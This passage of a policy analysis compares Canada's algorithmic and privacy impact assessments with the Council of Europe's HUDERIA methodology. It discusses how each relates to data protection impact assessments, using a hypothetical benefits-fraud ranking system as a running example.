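| Approval | The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or a delegate | The programme's executive and the official responsible for personal information banks |
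| Publication | The final results | A summary |
| Privacy Commissioner | No compulsory role | Receives every completed PIA and can make recommendations |
| Follow-up | Safeguards according to the impact level | The measures in the PIA, with an annual review |

The institution first fills in a privacy checklist to record whether it needs a PIA, and two officials must approve the checklist. The checklist resembles the Dutch pre-scan DPIA and moves the decision on the PIA to the start of the project, which version 2 of FRAIA does not do. The Government of Canada's *Privacy Impact Assessments* (2024) tells staff to finish every step, including approval and submission to the Commissioner, before launch.

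Canadian institutions send all their completed PIAs to the Privacy Commissioner, an independent officer of Parliament. They must consider and respond to any recommendations, but they don't need the Commissioner's approval. An EU regulator sees far fewer of these documents because controllers consult it only about remaining high risks. *OPC's Guide to the Privacy Impact Assessment Process*, from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, sets out the legal requirements and privacy principles that institutions should consider.

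No such outside body receives the AIA. The questionnaire lists the Commissioner's office as one of many groups, inside and outside the department, that the department may have consulted. The rules on submitting PIAs don't require a department to attach the AIA, although the Commissioner can request related information. The Commissioner could therefore review the benefits agency's match with tax records without seeing how the ranking treats single parents. The public gets the full AIA but only a summary of the PIA.

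### When a system needs only one of them

A system can need an AIA but no PIA, because the directive's definition of clients includes businesses. An example is software that helps officials decide whether a pharmaceutical company may sell a product, provided the software uses no personal information.

It is more common for a programme to need a PIA but no AIA than the reverse, because most programmes that use personal information involve no automated judgement. One example is a benefits office that uses a computer only to check a legal age limit. The Canada Revenue Agency also needs a PIA but no AIA, because it must follow the privacy rules but is exempt from the directive. The same is true of a system that a department bought in 2018 and has not changed.

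Some harmful systems may need neither assessment. The police patrol software in Lawrence-Archer's example uses no personal data, and it would probably fall outside the directive too, because it makes no administrative decision about a particular client.

### How many AIAs departments publish

In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Secretariat staff members Bitar, Hall and Deshaies counted five AIAs on the portal. In a briefing for 2019–20, the government's IT agency had documented more than 300 AI projects at various stages. The gap doesn't show that 295 projects broke the rules, because many would not have involved administrative decisions or reached the public, and the directive covers only systems from April 2020 onwards.

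The three officials said the number was low mainly because of that start date, and added that the pandemic had diverted staff. They also thought many institutions might never have heard of the directive or might not know what it covered. The Secretariat had not disciplined anyone for non-compliance.

Some departments had published their AIAs only after the system was running. The directive did not set a deadline, so the officials proposed one. They also noticed that its data rules covered a system's inputs but not its outputs. In the benefits case, the suspicion score is sensitive information about a household, and a leak could do real damage. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* announced the changes to departments. The amended directive requires them to publish the AIA before launch and to protect the data a system generates, and it refers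 them to the privacy directive for that protection.

In their review, Bitar and colleagues also drew on the Privacy Commissioner's principles for COVID-19 contact-tracing apps, under which a measure must be necessary for a specific purpose, tailored to it and likely to work. They suggested that departments explain in the AIA why they want to automate. The questionnaire now has a section on this, including whether the department considered alternatives without automation.

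Kaye reports that the number of published AIAs had risen to 22 by August 2024, with nearly half from the immigration department. Twenty-two is still few for 97 institutions over more than five years. However, neither count gives a compliance rate, because none of these accounts includes the number of systems that needed an AIA.

Deshaies, one of the officials Kaye interviewed, acknowledged that the quality of AIAs varied but said it had improved. IT departments had often completed the early AIAs, and Deshaies suggested that technical staff without a legal or human rights background may be ill-equipped to do so. The Dutch evaluators reached a similar conclusion about FRAIA. Departments don't have to work with the Secretariat's team on their answers, though Deshaies thought the assessments were more robust when they did.

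Publishing the AIAs has helped outsiders. They are the immigration lawyer William Tao's main public source on the systems that sort his clients' applications. The department released one AIA with its analysis of the system's effects by gender, age and other characteristics. Tao and his colleagues learned from this analysis that travel history and country of origin influenced how the system categorised applicants. A PIA summary alone would be unlikely to reveal that.

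A good record on one assessment doesn't guarantee a good record on the other. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, discusses a 2025 news story about how the federal institution responsible for immigration mishandled asylum seekers' personal information. One criticism was that it had not completed a PIA. The story does not appear to concern an automated system, but the same part of government had published the most AIAs.

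### The fourth review and the overlap

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat responded to the compliance problem in its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) by proposing that the responsible assistant deputy minister approve each AIA. Before launch, that official would also have to approve a summary of how the system meets the directive and send it to the Secretariat, which would publish an annual overview. The Secretariat also proposed ending the exemption for officers of Parliament, including the Privacy Commissioner.

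At least some of this has become policy. The 2026 AIA page requires departments to approve their AIAs as well as update them, and refers to two reporting duties, up from one in the 2023 directive. A named official who has signed a statement has more reason to check it, but the Secretariat would still rely on departments to recognise that their systems are covered.

One aim of the review was to reduce redundancy with other Treasury Board policies. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) dropped a requirement on IT continuity that duplicated security policy. The proposals did not do the same for privacy. The question about the PIA is essentially identical in the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2024) and in the final 2025 version, which adds a question on the accuracy of personal information.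 Keeping the PIA question is defensible, since it takes a minute to answer and reminds the team to do a PIA. The repeated descriptions of data, sources and sharing take longer to write, and the Secretariat left those in place.

Compared with the 2024 draft, the final version also adds questions on whether the department consulted the clients most affected and whether the training data are biased. But it omits a proposed question that would have made departments state whether the system's effectiveness in meeting clients' needs exceeded its potential impacts. That question was the closest the AIA came to the proportionality test in FRAIA. Without it, the benefits agency has to describe the trade-offs it considered and rate the harm to claimants, but it does not have to conclude that finding more fraud justifies that harm.

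## The Council of Europe's HUDERIA and its rule against merging

Of the three tools, only HUDERIA has a sentence against merging it with other assessments. The sentence is in the second part, which governments approved in February 2026. The drafters, however, had at first treated the DPIA as a possible model. HUDERIA is voluntary, so the sentence has no legal force. It is also unclear whether the sentence covers DPIAs.

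### How the design moved away from the DPIA

The work began in CAHAI, a temporary Council of Europe committee on AI that ran from 2019 to 2021. *Human Rights, Democracy and Rule of Law Impact Assessment of AI systems* (2021), a provisional draft for the committee's policy group, surveyed existing tools, including Canada's AIA and a new method for doing a DPIA on automated decisions. The method centred on the GDPR, but the drafters thought they might be able to generalise it into a broader model.

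They also wanted a short initial test, with criteria modelled on the ones that trigger a DPIA, so that only riskier systems would need a full assessment. They recommended guiding questions like those in DPIA questionnaires. They wanted to avoid two problems with DPIAs. Companies had found them difficult, and there were so many methods that the results were hard to compare.

The later sections of the draft discuss how to fit the new assessment in with other duties. The drafters warned that a company might face needless costs if its general human rights assessment and its AI assessment were not aligned, and that each might miss risks the other would catch. They suggested that one department could handle both. They also wanted certification, audits, regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products) and automated monitoring to build on the assessment, since a version that diverged from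 what regulators required would be "unjustifiably costly and burdensome". The same argument applies to DPIAs, though they are not among these mechanisms.

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, then turned the outline into a detailed method. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) would have linked the DPIA to the human rights assessment. Under this proposal, the team starts a project by checking whether its organisation has already done a DPIA or any other impact assessment, and reviews any it finds. The team also completes a DPIA, draws on it in the human rights assessment and includes it as evidence in an "assurance case", a documented argument that the system meets its goals.

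The Turing proposal was also stricter than the adopted version. Its questionnaire had more than 50 items and generated instructions from the answers. If a highly automated system could harm people and had no means of human intervention, the team would get a message to stop. The adopted version has no such messages.

In May 2022 the secretariat of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, CAHAI's successor, still planned to put HUDERIA in an appendix to a binding treaty, according to the Council of Europe's *Outline of HUDERIA Risk and Impact Assessment Methodology* (2022). The Council of Europe adopted the treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, in 2024 without that appendix. The committee adopted HUDERIA's general methodology separately in November 2024 and detailed resources for its first step, COBRA, a year later. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member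 governments, approved those resources on 25 February 2026.

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) contains both parts of HUDERIA. Any public or private body can use them voluntarily. Countries that join the organisation's AI treaty must meet its basic requirements for managing AI risks, but they can use all of HUDERIA, parts of it or something else to do so.

### Four elements and four variables

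A team normally starts with COBRA, the context-based risk analysis. The team describes the system, identifies risk factors, maps possible harm and decides how much further assessment the system needs. It can stop there if harm is unlikely or insignificant. Further assessment is also unnecessary if the organisation drops the system because it is incompatible with human rights.

In the optional stakeholder engagement process, the team works out whom the system affects, considers which viewpoints its own members lack, and chooses how to consult people. In the risk and impact assessment, it re-examines the harm it found earlier and looks for more. It then writes a mitigation plan, with measures in order of preference: avoid the harm, reduce it, restore people to their earlier situation, or compensate them. The plan also assigns responsibilities and, where appropriate, sets out how people can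 seek a remedy. The team should repeat the process as the system or its surroundings change.

The team rates each possible harm on four variables:

- scale, or how serious the harm is
- scope, or how many people it affects, who they are and for how long
- reversibility, or how far people can return to their earlier situation
- probability, or how likely the harm is

Scale, scope and reversibility together make up severity. HUDERIA has no formula for combining the variables, so one agency can use a points system and another a written judgement. In Canada, by contrast, every department calculates its AIA score the same way.

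In 2021 the drafters wanted the assessment only to identify risks, and to let national authorities weigh them against benefits. COBRA now includes that weighing. Its "zero questions" cover whether existing methods would solve the problem better, whether the data are good enough and whether the effects are fair across groups. This increases the overlap with the DPIA, which also covers necessity and proportionality.

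### Where privacy comes in

The COBRA resources contain 34 questions on risk factors, three of them mainly about privacy. B.5.2 covers personal data in the design and development of the system. The risks include an unclear legal basis, reuse of data for a new purpose and re-identification of people in anonymised data. C.1.1 covers personal data, including sensitive data, that the system processes in operation. C.1.2 covers systems that profile people, make predictions about them or steer their behaviour. It also covers the risk that those people never learn what data the system uses or why it produced a result.

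Another resource lists 17 areas of concern, from physical integrity to the rule of law, with privacy and data protection fourth. A further list matches these areas with sectors. It oddly omits privacy from the entries on public education and peaceful assembly, even though the latter mentions surveillance of assemblies and identification of participants. The lists are only illustrative, but a team that relied on them might overlook privacy, so a DPIA would be a useful check.

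Yet neither part of HUDERIA mentions DPIAs or PIAs by name. The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) is meant to be compatible with other frameworks. It names several standards bodies, the AI risk framework of the US standards agency NIST and the AI Act's FRIA, but no privacy assessment. The drafters were also writing for countries outside Europe, but that probably doesn't explain why they left out the EU's DPIA, since they included the FRIA, which is also an EU instrument.

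The resources cite four articles of Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's updated data protection treaty, as relevant to privacy. The four do not include Article 10, which requires organisations to examine the likely impact of data processing before they start.

### What the sentence on merging covers

The sentence is in the explanation of question A.2.1, which is about whether the system will operate in a heavily regulated sector. The Council of Europe notes that HUDERIA deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, while obligations on matters such as financial stability, medical safety or cybersecurity stay under their own rules. A team may cite existing assessments or certifications, compulsory or voluntary, to support its HUDERIA analysis, "but they do not replace or merge with it". The Council's example is a bank that predicts which borrowers will default.

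Taken on its own, the wording covers a DPIA, which is an existing and often compulsory assessment. The context suggests a narrower reading, because the reason for keeping a bank's financial checks separate does not apply to a DPIA. Data protection law applies in every sector, and a DPIA concerns a human right that HUDERIA also covers. The rule probably still includes DPIAs, since the sentence makes no exceptions and a typical DPIA leaves out much of what HUDERIA covers, but the drafters may well not have had DPIAs in mind.

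Even on the broad reading, the sentence applies only to assessments that already exist. An agency can't attach a finished DPIA and treat its HUDERIA as done, but it could write one new document that meets the DPIA requirements and answers the HUDERIA questions. A state could also add COBRA questions to its national DPIA form, since it may adapt HUDERIA or use only parts of it. According to the preface, the resources are neither examples of best practice nor minimum standards.

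The sentence is therefore a default that users can change. If they keep it, the assessments stay separate and HUDERIA refers to the DPIA. A team that also copies facts from the DPIA into its COBRA answers is already linking the two.

### The benefits agency goes through COBRA

The table shows how fully the benefits agency could answer seven of the questions by citing a completed DPIA as evidence.

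| COBRA question | What the DPIA provides | What the agency still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A.4.1, existing bias | Little | Whether past checks fell too heavily on single parents |
| B.1.1, alternatives to AI | Whether less data would do | Whether random or manual selection would work as well |
| B.5.2, personal data in development | The legal ground for training on past checks, and the safeguards | Very little |
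| B.6.1, bias in the model | The list of data fields | Whether household composition acts as a proxy for sex |
| C.1.1, personal data in use | Nearly the whole answer | Very little |
| C.1.2, profiling | What the agency tells claimants about their data | How to explain a score in plain language |
| C.5.1, automation | Whether a person takes the decision | Whether investigators trust the list too much |

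The material on the other questions fits the agency's case closely. The area on social security covers AI that detects incorrect benefit payments and the severe consequences that mistakes can have for vulnerable people. The list of protected characteristics includes parental status, which is not on the list in the Dutch General Equal Treatment Act, so the agency could record the effect on single parents directly.

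The agency would then rate the main harm, a false alarm that leaves a household without payments. The scale is serious, because the household may be unable to pay its rent. The scope is at most 5,000 households a year, and single parents are probably overrepresented among them. The harm is only partly reversible, since the agency can pay the arrears but can't undo an eviction. The agency can't estimate the probability until it has tested error rates by group, and its DPIA may not include such a test.

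The agency also could not yet show that the effects are fair across groups, which is one of the zero questions. It should either reconsider the ranking or go on to the remaining elements. In the mitigation plan, continuing to pay people during a check would rank above paying arrears afterwards, because HUDERIA puts avoiding harm before repairing it.

### Reactions to the proposal and the adopted text

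ECNL, a European non-profit law centre, and Data & Society, a US research institute, commented on the early proposal while CAHAI was still at work. They welcomed the plan for a binding framework but emphasised that the Council of Europe had a lot to do before it had a workable, tested method. It has since done some of that work. Its launch announcement, *AI Risk and Impact Assessment*, describes a three-day course in Strasbourg for around 90 officials, lawyers, technologists and campaigners. As of April 2026, however, the detailed resources on stakeholder engagement had not yet appeared.

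Comments on the adopted methodology often only describe it. *Council of Europe Publishes Aid for AI Impact Assessments*, a news item on the European law site eucrim, presents HUDERIA as a complement to other frameworks. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) credits it with promoting alignment with technical standards and the FRIA. Both repeat the Council of Europe's stated aims, which is not evidence that HUDERIA achieves them.

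*Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot assessment of software from Seoul National University that explains which genes contribute to a person's risk score for type 2 diabetes. One of the authors works on AI for the Council of Europe. The group used the COBRA resources before they were published and had ChatGPT draft the list of human rights issues. Under the heading "Overlapping IAs" (impact assessments), the group recorded that the software would probably need a DPIA. The published resources have no such heading, so it may come from an earlier draft or from ChatGPT. The entry records no test of how the two assessments would work together.

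In the pilot, Beuthan and colleagues had to revise the AI-generated text significantly, and they found the review complicated because nobody in the group could explain the text or felt responsible for it. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) criticizes the adopted HUDERIA for having no empirical basis for judging whether a language model can reason about rights, whether the model is being assessed or helping to do the assessment. In that paper's own small pilot, leading models regularly did poorly at identifying the human rights issues in a case. This matters for the reuse of DPIAs because a busy agency could have a chatbot fill in COBRA from its DPIA. The privacy answers would probably be good, and staff might not notice what was missing from the rest.

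Hardly anyone else has commented on the link between HUDERIA and DPIAs, and the sentence on merging is still new. An agency in the EU could object that an open-ended third assessment, on top of the DPIA and the FRIA, would only add work. The Council of Europe would reply that COBRA allows the assessment to end early for low-risk systems, and that states may adapt HUDERIA or use only the parts they need.

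That answer suits a government that is designing its own tool and can borrow the questions it lacks. It is less help to a single agency, where somebody has to decide which of the 34 questions to skip. In 2021 the drafters also complained that the variety of DPIA methods made results hard to compare, and HUDERIA will have the same problem if every state adapts it in its own way.
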